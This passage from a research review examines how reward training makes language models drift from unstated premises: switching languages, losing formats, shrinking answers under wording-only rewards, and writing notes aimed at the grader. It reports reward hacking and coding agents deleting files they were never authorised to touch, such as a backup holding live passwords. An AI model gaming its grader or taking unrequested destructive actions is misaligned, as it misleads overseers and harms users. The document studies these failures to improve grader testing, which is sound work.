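On easy problems, Korean reasoning is often good enough that English answers score little higher than the rest of their group, but on hard problems the English answers may be the only correct ones. The model also switched languages on questions outside mathematics. On a general knowledge test in Korean, 23% of its words were Korean after the harder training, compared with 72% after the easier training.

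After training on Korean worked solutions to the same problems, including the harder ones, the model still wrote 97% of its words in Korean. The switch therefore arose when the model generated its own answers and the reward selected among them, not from the problems alone. However, training on the worked solutions produced much lower accuracy on the harder test, 30.9% compared with 46.7%.

### The cost of a language reward

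To keep Llama answering in Ukrainian, the paper gave each correct answer 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.5, proportional to its share of Ukrainian words. Two alternatives were a fixed bonus for mostly Ukrainian answers and a filter that discards mostly English answers and samples new ones.

| Training | Correct answers | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| With reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
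| With bonus for mostly Ukrainian answers | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| With filter for mostly English answers | 63.8% | 88.0% |

All three largely prevented the switch. The untrained model solved about 54% of the problems, so the first language reward kept about half of the 17-point gain in accuracy. Training on problems in Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English together had a similar effect, and produced 80% Ukrainian words and 63.5% correct answers. Adding Korean alone did not help.

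The language reward reduced performance much less in DeepSeek's test, perhaps because DeepSeek's model mixed two languages it had learned well, whereas Llama had to switch from a much stronger language to a weaker one. If so, better training in Ukrainian before the reinforcement learning would reduce both the performance lost by enforcing the premise and the incentive to break it. The policy can also exploit a language reward, for example by producing text that passes the language check without helping the user.

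### Does the language of private reasoning matter?

One could object that much of this drift is harmless. A user who asks in Ukrainian how to remove limescale wants an answer in Ukrainian and may never see the reasoning behind it. If the model reasons better in English and then answers in Ukrainian, it has not broken any premise of the request, and a reward that forces it to reason in Ukrainian makes the answer worse without benefiting the user.

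This objection does not apply to the translation model or the medical agent, because their output itself was in the wrong language. It does not apply to the mathematics models either, because they wrote the working and the result as one response, and *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* reports that the collapsed models used English for both. The working is the most important part of the answer for a pupil who wants to learn how to solve the problem. In one example, a model gave an all-English answer to a Japanese question about roses and dahlias in a vase.

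DeepSeek-R1 separates its reasoning from its answer, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the model may use English for both when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. The company's reward model for helpfulness scored only the final part of each response, so it could not have directly affected the language of the reasoning. Whether it penalised answers in the wrong language would depend on its preference pairs.

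Researchers also disagree about whether mixing languages helps a model reason. The drop in performance under language rewards suggests that it does. In *Logic-RL*, however, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) concluded that mixing hinders reasoning and recommended a penalty for it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, using fixed rules to score the format and the answer. Chinese words gradually appeared in the model's English responses, but responses that contained certain foreign words generally scored lower.

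Xie and colleagues' evidence is a correlation, and the puzzles varied in difficulty. If hard puzzles lead to both more mistakes and more mixing, responses with Chinese words would score lower even if the Chinese words did no harm. The two sets of findings also concern different behaviour. Xie and colleagues looked at isolated foreign words in a language that the model already handled well, while Llama switched its whole response from a weaker language to a stronger one. Quite possibly, the isolated words are a symptom of confusion and switching the whole response helps. The accuracy figures for Llama are good evidence that switching helps, at least in small models.

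Even when switching languages is useful, it is a problem if people need to read the reasoning, for example to check a medical answer or to look for signs that a model is misbehaving. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests a compromise in which the model reasons internally and then gives a short explanation in the user's language. Since users care most about the language of the answer, a developer could apply the language reward only to the final answer and let the model reason in any language. The paper did not test this. Its language rewards and filter counted the words of the whole response, so the accuracy Llama lost under them reflects having to reason in Ukrainian as well as answer in it.

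## Do trained models drift on format, scope and addressee?

Models have drifted on format in a few documented training runs, and in one of them the model also stopped answering the question. The main studies of scope test finished models, so they can't show whether reward training caused the failures. There is very little evidence on drift in addressee.

### More boxed answers, worse reading

Raj and colleagues compared their multilingual model before and after the training run in which Latin-script answers earned more reward. The model had first learned from example answers. It was then trained with 40 steps of GRPO on mathematics, structured data, office tools and multiple-choice questions, using rewards that did not measure an answer's language or length.

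On MATH, a large set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 48.69 to 84.76. XQuAD is a reading test in which the model should answer a question with a phrase from a given passage, and its F1 score measures how well the words of the answer match the correct phrase. This score rose by 11.71 points in English but fell by 19.32 points in Indian languages, from 36.51 to 17.19.

Most of the fall in scores probably occurred because the model switched to English. The share of English answers to the Indian-language questions rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. An English answer shares few words with a Hindi phrase, so it scores close to zero even if it is correct. Wordier answers do not explain the loss, because regrading to allow extra prose around the phrase changed the scores by at most 0.24 points. The model could still write in these languages, since its translations into them improved.

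The gain in mathematics has more to do with format than the headline figure suggests. The MATH scorer expects the final answer in a box, and gave very little credit to answers without one:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a box | 55.2% | 91.6% |
| Correct, among answers with a box | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Correct, among answers without a box | 1.5% | 11.4% |

If b is the share of answers with a box, a the accuracy of those answers and u the accuracy of the rest, then

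score = b × a + (1 − b) × u

Raising b from 55.2% to 91.6% while a stays at 91.1% adds about 33 points. That is 95.2% of the total gain, which comes to 34.8 points when all 5,000 problems count equally. (The figure of 36.07 is an average over seven subject areas.)

This calculation does not prove that the model could already solve the problems it had left unboxed. Before training, it may have boxed mainly the answers to easy problems, and Raj and colleagues did not regrade the unboxed answers. But their other results suggest that its skill changed much less than its MATH score. Before training, the model solved 72.9% of the problems from AIME 2025, a harder competition, so it is unlikely to have failed half of MATH for lack of ability. Training raised its AIME score by only 1.5 points.

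The model in this run moved towards the convention of boxing its answer, whereas some models in the earlier mathematics runs, where a lenient verifier gave credit for unboxed answers, moved away from it.

### A language reward for the final answer only

Raj and colleagues also tried the compromise of rewarding the language of the final answer while leaving the reasoning free. They trained a second model from the same starting point and added instruction-following tasks in Indian languages. The reward on these tasks was

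reward = share of instructions followed + 0.3 × share of answer words in the right script − 0.3 × repetition

The table compares the two models with their common starting point. IFEval-Hindi tests instruction following, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | Starting point | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, Indian languages (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | 50.44 |
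| IFEval-Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 | 72.29 |
| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | 86.76 |
| AIME 2025 | 72.92 | 74.38 | 65.42 |
| LiveCodeBench | 51.35 | 61.27 | 48.21 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.67 | 77.26 | 63.34 |

The second model wrote more readably than the starting model and kept the gain on MATH, but it did worse on harder mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The language reward also failed at its most direct purpose, keeping output in the right script. On a translated instruction-following test, the share of output in that script fell from 95.1% before training to 84.6% after it, even though the model followed more of the instructions.

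The size of the reward may be part of the reason. An answer entirely in the wrong script loses at most 0.3, while following one more instruction out of three gains 0.33. If the model can follow an instruction more easily in English, switching can still raise its total reward.

Raj and colleagues trained a model that learned to follow a stated language requirement but not to infer an unstated one. When prompts named Hindi as the language for the answer, 20 steps of training raised the share of answers in the right script from 38.4% to 90.5%. When prompts only implied the language or referred to it indirectly, the share stayed near zero. An early version trained only on Indian-language data had the opposite fault and answered English prompts in Indian scripts. The researchers corrected this by including English prompts designed to prevent the switch, which made up 9.9% of the final training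 prompts.

It is unclear which change restored the reading score. The second run differed from the first in its tasks, reward terms, English prompts, number of answers per group (8 instead of 16) and scaling of small differences in reward. Practice on the added tasks could have produced the whole improvement without any language reward. A run with those tasks but no language reward would separate the two explanations. The main comparison also uses one run of each kind, and Raj and colleagues tested the models weeks apart. Their results show that the loss in reading was avoidable, but are weak evidence that the language reward prevented it.

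### A judge that reads the whole answer

In the next round, Raj and colleagues replaced the task-specific graders with a judge that read answers as a user would. It received the conversation and two complete answers, reasoned about them and scored each one. They had trained it on preference pairs, most of them from their own Indian-language data.

Training the second model with this judge for 20 steps cut its reading score from 50.44 to 19.34. With another version of the reward, which added several terms, including a bonus of 0.25 for answering in the prompt's script, the score fell to 17.67. On a different test, which also supplied a passage in an Indian language but asked the model to follow instructions, the score rose from 60.0 to 62.1 in the first run and 64.0 in the second.

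A grader can detect a feature of an answer but give it no weight, or the wrong weight. The best answer in the reading test is a few words copied from the passage, but a judge trained on general preferences may score a full sentence with some explanation higher. Raj and colleagues suggest this preference but did not measure it. Answers did become longer, even though the reward included a bonus for the shortest answer that the judge scored well. In judge-trained runs that started from the first model, the median answer was between 83 and 210 characters at the points they measured, whereas the second model's median had been 18 before judge training.

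If they are right, the judge rewarded responses that broke the format premise, which is worse than ignoring it. They could check this with violation pairs, in which the judge compares the bare phrase with the same phrase inside a helpful sentence.

A judge may also miss a plainly visible breach. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), people checked 305 pieces of model output, each against one stated requirement, and found 78 breaches. The judge Gemma-4-31B caught 10 of them when given the full request and the full document, and 33 when it saw only the part of the document the requirement applied to. Gemma was told exactly what to look for, unlike a judge of unstated premises.

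The damage to the reading score was largely reversible. Raj and colleagues used distillation, training the weakened model to match the earlier model's next-word probabilities without using a reward. After 20 steps, the score was back to 47.13. They tested this on one line of models and one benchmark, so it isn't clear whether other lost behaviors would return as easily.

### Rewards that check only the wording

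The *LIFT* experiments also include the clearest case of a model that stopped answering the question. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain, a public set of prompts with constraints on wording and layout that a program can check. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The program does not check whether the answer addresses the request. One prompt contains a mathematics question and requires quotations nested at least three levels deep, but the reward depends only on the quotation marks.

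Over 390 steps, the answers to separate test prompts shrank drastically:

| | Start | Step 180 | Step 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 114 | 28.5 | 18 |

By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum, and some high-scoring answers consisted of little more than the words the constraints required. Later ones included empty section headings and long repetitions of a single phrase. By the end, 38% of all answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8.

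The checker's score did not depend on the question, but that alone would not make answers shorter. They probably became shorter because each extra sentence is another chance to break a constraint, such as a ban on a certain word, and adds nothing to the reward. Short answers would then score higher on average, which is one of the conditions for drift.

Standard tests of instruction following would not have revealed the problem. The model's score rose from 27.0% to 43.0% on IFBench, which has the same kind of constraints as IFTrain, and fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points on two tests with broader criteria. Those declines are small, so the collapse in length is much stronger evidence of harm.

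Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative training set, LIFT-Train, in which the model drafts a document and a judge checks whether it covers the required content. When the same base model was trained on this set, the median length of its answers stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and none of its high-scoring answers had fewer than 30 words. Because a document with several sections is naturally longer than a chat reply, the researchers also tried a version without an outline, with IFTrain-style constraints, and again found no collapse.

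The topics still differed, since LIFT-Train prompts request drafts on encyclopaedia subjects while IFTrain uses real chat requests. Adding a content check to the IFTrain prompts would be a cleaner test. Even so, there is good evidence that a reward for wording alone can make a model stop answering the question.

### Formats that other programs rely on

Format matters even more when the reader is a program, because a program can't guess what the author meant. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write small tools. Each tool is a Python function with a schema, a machine-readable description of the function's name and inputs. If the schema names a function that isn't in the code, no model can call the tool.

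In an early version of the system, the share of tools with this mismatch changed quickly:

| Training step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function name missing from the code | 23.4% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 14.1% |

The model had learned the convention and then partly lost it within two steps, though it still followed it more often than at the start. A fixed checker gave these tools zero and ended the attempt. The reward also included a judge, whose instructions favoured descriptive names and well-organised code but omitted the requirement that the names match. The system only halved the judge's score for a mismatch.

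Tam and colleagues argue that this partial credit encouraged the error, but their figures make it unlikely to be the main cause. A broken tool with a judge score of 0.4 would earn 0.2, because the judge's score has a weight of 0.5. The average reward was about 2.1 at step 5, so this tool would normally fall far below its group's average and become less likely. They also report that the system stopped these attempts before the judge scored them.

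Their other explanation is more convincing. Code with several helper functions had tended to score well, and the model used this style more and more until its code no longer included the function named in the schema. If so, the reward favoured a style that made mismatches more likely, rather than the mismatch itself. The episode covers seven steps of one run, so it shows how quickly a model can stop following a convention but not how often this happens.

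Raj and colleagues saw another format change in their second model, whose training tasks alternated between a tool call and its result. After training, the model usually made a single call even when a test expected several at once, and its scores on those parts of the test fell close to zero. Given another turn, it supplied the missing call in 95 of 96 cases, so it could make the calls but had learned to make them one at a time, as in its training tasks. The same habit may have helped on one set of multi-turn tasks, where its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 58.0%.

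### Scope in finished models

The best-known results on scope come from coding agents, which can change or delete files as well as write text. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents take actions the user never authorised in *Overeager Coding Agents*. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup containing the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running Sonnet 4.6.

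Each of 76 scenarios came in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent had permission to do. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Claude Code went out of scope with three different models:

| Model | Permission stated | Permission unstated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The agents respected limits much better when they could read them than when they had to infer them. The size of this effect is uncertain. The 76 scenarios come from a hand-curated pilot, and Qu and colleagues treat the differences as an upper bound. In a larger set that also varied the wording of the request, the files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to a statistically insignificant 2.6. In a second version of the small set, MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the statement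 was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

The software around the model had a larger effect. Across all 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent program that tends to ask before it continues. Both ran the same model, so differences in training can't explain the gap.

Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined a milder form of overreach in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They compared 18 recent models' successful solutions to real programming problems with the changes human developers made. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 such problems, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Outside test files the ratio was only 1.09, and for code alone it was 0.86.

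Most of the difference consisted of tests that the agents added. Whether these breach the scope premise depends on the user. Someone who asks for a bug fix may not want extra files to review, but the added tests caught 68.1% of the small bugs that the researchers planted, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files.

Goel and colleagues also undid each block of changes in turn and reran the task's tests to see whether the solution needed it. By this measure, 88.7% of agents' code was necessary, compared with 86.4% of developers' code. However, the tests don't cover everything a change is meant to do. Under a stricter check that also looked at how the program behaved, developers' code scored 4.5 points higher than agents' code. Of the agents' unneeded blocks, 89% changed what the program did, so a reviewer can't safely skip them.

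Results were also less favourable on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in which the agent builds new features, where 58% of the extra edits were code and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. At least for ordinary bug fixes, the number of changed lines greatly overstates how far agents exceed their task.

The phone-assistant test by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter covers scope along with privacy, accessibility and other unstated needs. GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 in 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is consistent with drift, but the releases may differ in many ways besides the rewards used to train them.

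All three studies test finished models, and none shows that reward training caused the failures. Reward training is still a plausible cause. The SWE-bench grading program restores the original test files before it runs, so any tests an agent adds do not affect its result. A model trained on the same kind of grading would have no direct reason to add tests or to leave them out. But Goel and colleagues did not study how the 18 models were trained, and the habit of adding tests could just as well come from example solutions written by careful programmers. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same scope tests on one model before and after its reinforcement learning.

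### Writing to the wrong reader

A model can break the addressee premise by writing for its grader. The few reports of this come from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge marks one by one. *OPD Before RL* (2026) finds that its judge can give high scores to responses that assert their own correctness. To measure how much these claims affected the scores, the researchers had the judge grade the responses again, with instructions to ignore such claims unless something else in the response supported them and to quote the text that met each criterion on content.

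*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that He et al. earlier saw models fool the judge with "verbose self-evaluations". He et al. proposed extra rubric criteria to counter this.

These reports suggest that a judge can reward something close to the note at the end of the kettle answer, which assures the grader that the answer is complete. They are weak evidence of addressee drift, because the same sentence could be meant for the user. A user who asks for a five-part report may like to read that all five parts are there. The evidence would be stronger if such claims became more common during training without any improvement in the content.

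A model can also confuse the person who makes a request with the person who will receive the result. While preparing their data, Goldstein and colleagues asked a language model to reword a task description as a natural-sounding request for another model. The first model sometimes followed the description's instructions itself and returned a request in capital letters, or in German with emoji. The researchers suspect that better prompting would prevent most of these errors, and there is no evidence linking the errors to a reward.

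The same confusion could appear in summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used human comparisons to train a policy that summarises Reddit posts, many of which ask other users for advice. A summary should tell a reader what the post is about, but a policy could ask for the advice instead. The raters only chose the better summary overall, so their labels do not record whether it addressed the right reader.

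## How can premises be listed and tested before training?

A label that records only which answer is better doesn't show which premises the rater had in mind, so developers have to look for premises elsewhere. They can use written rules for models and graders, studies of what prompts leave out, interviews with users, and automated searches for a grader's blind spots. They can then test the grader on violation pairs for each premise before training.

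### Rules that companies have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguished defaults that only an explicit instruction can override from guidelines, which context can also override. For example, a request to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A list of premises needs the same distinction. "Answer in the language of the question" works best as a guideline, because earlier messages may show that a Ukrainian speaker wants to practise English.

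In 2025 OpenAI argued that a model could in theory derive some defaults from broader principles, but that doing so mid-conversation was impractical and made behaviour less predictable. In October 2026, its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a less detailed version, organised around five values and intended to have models use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a case. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a subsection on context and a default on following social norms.

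A capable model may format its answers sensibly without a rule about bulleted lists. But testing a grader requires specific rules, because "care", one of the five values, isn't enough to determine which of two answers should score higher. The older, longer versions may therefore be more useful for testing than the current one.

The examples in such documents can serve as first drafts of violation pairs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and give no guidance on hard cases. Obvious cases are fine for a first test of a grader, since everyone agrees which answer should win, but they don't show where a premise stops applying.

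Instructions for graders can also remove a premise on purpose. In an experiment on reward models in *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 to compare answers only on logic, accuracy and depth, and to ignore language, formatting and length. These instructions make sense in a study of reasoning quality, but a developer who reused them to train a chat assistant would be telling the judge not to enforce several premises that users care about.

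Written rules probably also miss many premises that models have never broken, because their authors had no reason to think of them.

### What prompts leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that language models correctly infer 41.1% of the requirements that prompts leave unspecified. It also found that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changes, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%. This would make sense if models meet many premises by default and further training does not preserve that behavior. However, a new model differs from the old one in many other ways, which could also explain worse results.

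Stating every requirement in the prompt did not consistently help, because models can follow only so many instructions and some requirements conflict. A judge with a long list of criteria could have the same trouble, so developers should rank the premises they collect.

Finished answers can reveal requirements that the request omitted. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, used this to generate advice on what a prompt should specify:

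1. A language model reads a short request, a correct answer and a draft guideline, and writes a fuller prompt.
2. A second model answers the fuller prompt without seeing the original request or the correct answer.
3. A program scores the result, and the search revises the guideline to raise the score.

The first model could cheat by putting the solution in the prompt, so the researchers rejected prompts that copied too much of the correct answer.

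One guideline for small Python tasks advises users to state whether a function may change its inputs, whether the output keeps its original order, and exactly what the function returns. A program can test these premises about side effects and format. Prompts written with such guidelines improved results by 15.5% to 81.7% on average across mathematics, medical and coding tasks, although a language model stood in for the user.

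Like a reward model, the search can only learn about requirements that affect the score. If the tests for a Python function don't check the language of the comments, asking for Ukrainian comments never raises the score, so the search gets no signal to include that request in the guideline.

### Interviews with users

Requirements elicitation is software engineers' term for finding out what a client needs, often through interviews. *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models conduct these interviews. In each of 101 scenarios, a client asks for a website but leaves out requirements about interaction, content and visual style. GPT-5.1 played the client and revealed these requirements in response to the interviewer's questions.

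The best of seven models uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. The models did moderately well on interaction and content requirements but uncovered almost none of the style requirements. Reasoning before each question made the interviews shorter but did not reliably uncover more requirements.

A developer who has a model interview users may end up with a list of premises that includes few about format. But the visual style of a website is one client's taste, while nearly everyone who asks a question in Ukrainian wants an answer in Ukrainian. A model might easily list the premise that answers should be in the user's language if asked, even though it would never raise it in an interview.

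Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, instead analysed interviews that people had conducted. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelve transcripts from a cybersecurity company, along with a description of its software, and asked it to infer unstated needs. Two experts at the company rated the suggestions and on average found 75% of them useful. The study does not show how many unstated needs the model missed. Jin and colleagues could measure this only because they had a complete list of requirements for each website.

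The suggestions also concerned tasks the company could automate, such as writing up meeting notes, rather than conditions that everyone took for granted. Interviews are generally a poor way to find such conditions, because someone asked what makes good cleaning instructions might mention amounts and soaking times but probably not the language. Showing them a good answer in English would immediately reveal this premise.

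### Searching for a grader's blind spots

Another approach is to look at which outputs a grader scores highest and check what is wrong with them. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, applied it to COMET, the translation metric discussed earlier:

1. A translation model wrote 100 translations of each of about 2,000 sentences, from German into English or the reverse.
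2. COMET scored each translation repeatedly, with the other translations taking turns as the reference, and the researchers selected the one with the highest average score.
3. They compared these selections with those of an older metric, which measures overlapping strings of characters. COMET's selections contained more wrong numbers and names. In one, a musician left a band in 1980 instead of 1970.
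4. A program then looked for mismatched numbers in all the selections, and the researchers checked its findings by hand. About 7.2% of numbers were wrong in the selections of COMET's 2020 version and 16.6% in those of its 2021 version, compared with 4.4% and 4.6% for two older metrics.
5. Finally, they made small changes to correct translations and measured how far the 2020 version's score fell.

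The last step resembles a violation-pair test. These are the average falls in score:

| Change to a correct translation | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Wrong name | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Wrong ordinary noun | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Source sentence left untranslated | 0.59 | 1.45 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1.28 | 1.56 |

Replacing a whole noun with another lowered COMET's score at least five times as much as replacing a whole number. So the score did not fall more for nouns only because changing a letter often produces a misspelling, while changing a digit produces another valid number. The results also held when COMET received human translations as references, so the unusual references in step 2 do not explain them. This is good evidence that this version of COMET barely penalised wrong numbers.

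The table is also relevant to the language premise. When the task was to translate into English, leaving the sentence in German lowered the score less than half as much as writing something unrelated did.

Retraining only partly fixed the weakness. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples, each with a corrupted number or name and a lowered score. This made COMET more sensitive to such errors, but the translations it selected still contained more of them than those selected by the older metrics. The researchers suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers in very similar ways, which would be hard to undo by adding examples.

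A developer could use this method on a reward model by generating 100 answers to each of many Ukrainian questions and reading the highest-scoring ones. The method can only find breaches that occur in those answers. If one answer in 1,000 is in English, only about 10% of the sets of 100 contain an English answer, so the developer would need many questions.

#### Changing the inputs

A developer can also start with a list of changes and see how each affects the grader. Zang and colleagues did this with pairs of answers whose correct ranking they knew. They first used the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the reward model's confidence in the better answer. Then they changed either the prompt, for example by adding typing errors, or the answers, for example by translating them or adding Markdown formatting. The drop in confidence for each pair is the original confidence minus the new one, and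 the size of the effect is

effect = average drop / standard deviation of the drops

To check whether the average drop could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times. If the change has no systematic effect, rises and falls are equally likely, so the flipped data show how large an average drop can arise by chance. If c of B random versions have an average drop at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). They also designed a correction for testing many changes at once, since some will otherwise look significant by chance.

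One study tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of changes. On chat prompts, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, the highest number for any change. Typing errors in the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 11.

Zang and colleagues count any such drop as a fault, but this is the wrong standard for a language premise. If a tester translates only the better answer, confidence should drop because that answer now breaks the premise. If the tester translates both, the answers are still in the same language, so a drop suggests that the reward model scores content less accurately in that language. A direct test of the premise would compare an answer with its translation.

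They also trained language models with ten of the reward models, first on ordinary prompts and then on prompts and answers with these changes. The reward models that the changes had affected most tended to produce the largest declines in quality (a rank correlation of −0.88). This is encouraging, but they deliberately chose five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, which tends to make a correlation look stronger. The comparison used the GPT-5 judge instructed to ignore language, so the result does not show that the test predicts language drift.

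#### Having a model propose biases

A tester who starts with a list of changes can miss biases that nobody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases. The model sees two answers to the same prompt and which one scored higher, then describes behaviours that might explain the difference. Another model tests each proposal by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one, while changing as little else as possible. The proposal passes only if adding the behaviour raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score.

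The researchers then trained the proposing model further on the results. For one reward model, the share of proposals that passed both tests rose from 32% to 48%. About half still failed even though they sounded plausible, so the tests are still needed.

He et al. identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including padding, confident wording and repeating the user's own details. Another was "scope broadening", adding related material that the user did not ask for. In their example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from a model, and the answer also mentions other ways to measure performance. Favouring such an answer would mean rewarding a breach of the scope premise. But they also found that the same reward model tends to favour direct answers without digressions, so the effect may depend on the prompt.

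They then retrained three reward models on pairs in which the worse answer showed one of the biases. RM-Mistral's score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on targeting the biases.

The search drops any behaviour that both answers share. If both are in Ukrainian, the search will never identify language as important, which is the same gap that comparisons leave in the reward model.

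### A test with 200 violation pairs

Suppose a developer wants to check a reward model before using it to train a Ukrainian assistant. The first step is to write each premise as a sentence specific enough that two readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. The next is to choose a small edit that breaks it:

| Premise | Testable sentence | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Language | If the user writes in Ukrainian and nothing suggests another language, the answer is in Ukrainian | Translate the answer into English |
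| Question | The answer explains how to do what the user asked | Replace the steps with an equally long account of the cause |
| Scope | The answer covers only the task in the request | Add a paragraph about related tasks |
| Addressee | Every sentence is meant for the person who asked | Add a note telling the grader that the answer is complete |

The format premise can be tested the same way. To test the premise about side effects, the grader also needs a log of what the model did.

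The developer then collects 200 different Ukrainian how-to questions, including the one about the kettle, and a good answer to each. The questions differ because 20 edited versions of each of ten answers would mostly show how the reward model treats those ten answers. Someone who reads both Ukrainian and English checks a sample of the edits, since a translation that drops the amount of citric acid would test content as well as language.

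Rewriting an answer can change its score even if the rewrite breaks no premise, so the developer also has each answer paraphrased in Ukrainian as a control. The scope edit needs a second control, an equally long addition that the user would want, to separate the effect of scope from that of length.

The reward model scores both versions under the same prompt, in the input format it expects. The penalty for a breach is

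penalty = (score of the original − score of the edited version) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the scores that the policy's own answers to that prompt receive. Dividing by s puts the penalty on a scale similar to that of GRPO's advantages. The results might look like this. **All numbers in the table are invented**, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Edit | Edited version wins | Average penalty |
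|---|---|---|
| English translation | 34% (28 to 41) | 0.40 (0.26 to 0.54) |
| Answer to a different question | 6% (3 to 10) | 1.55 (1.41 to 1.69) |
| Paragraph about related tasks | 68% (61 to 74) | −0.47 (−0.61 to −0.33) |
| Note to the grader | 52% (45 to 59) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) |
| Ukrainian paraphrase (control) | 48% (41 to 55) | 0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) |

This reward model would enforce the question premise fairly well. It would neither reward nor penalize notes to the grader. It would reward answers that go beyond the request, unless the second control shows that it only rewards length.

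In the language test, the reward model penalises English on average but still scores the English answer higher in a third of the pairs, even though the content is the same. A developer who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that the model enforces the premise. In training, the policy's English answers may also have better content. If the better content adds more than 0.40 on this scale, English answers will score higher on average and can become more common.

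Drift also depends on how often the policy already writes in English, which the developer should measure by generating a few thousand answers before training.

With 200 pairs, the uncertainty in the share of wins is at most about 7 percentage points either way, and halving it takes four times as many pairs. If the edited version never wins, its true share of wins could still be as high as 1.5%. Two hundred pairs are therefore enough to find a grader that ignores a premise or rewards breaking it, but not to rule out rare failures that a policy could learn to exploit.

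### What is an incomplete list worth?

Every list of premises will be incomplete, and it is likely to miss the premises that almost every answer meets. People rarely write rules against mistakes they have never seen, users don't mention what they consider obvious, and searches through a model's outputs can only find breaches that occur. The missed premises are also the ones a reward model learns least about from preference pairs.

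Developers can roughly estimate how many premises they have missed by having two teams make lists independently. Suppose one team finds 20 premises, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the second team's premises, so its 20 may be about two thirds of all the premises, which would make 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams are likely to overlook the same obvious premises.

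Even a short list of premises would have covered most of the drift described earlier, which mainly concerned language, length and format. Researchers are more likely to report drift in properties they had thought to measure, so this is weaker evidence for a short list than it seems. Still, the same few premises caused problems in translation, medical questions and mathematics, so they are worth testing in any new reward model.

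A partial list can do harm if developers take a good result as proof that the grader is safe. Work by Lamparth and colleagues implies that correcting the reward for a listed premise can also push the policy towards breaking an unlisted one. The violation-pair test does not have this second risk because it leaves the reward unchanged.

The list also becomes more useful over time. When someone finds a new breach, the developer can add a premise and another 200 pairs, then run the whole set on every later reward model. Programmers similarly keep a test for each bug they have fixed so that they notice if it returns.

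## How can a listed premise be built into the reward, and what goes wrong?

When a test shows that a reward model ignores a premise such as language, a developer can retrain the reward model on examples that violate the premise, teach the policy to avoid violations before reinforcement learning starts, or add a separate language term to the reward. Each approach has worked for at least one premise, mostly in small models, and each has side effects.

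### Adding breaches to the grader's training data

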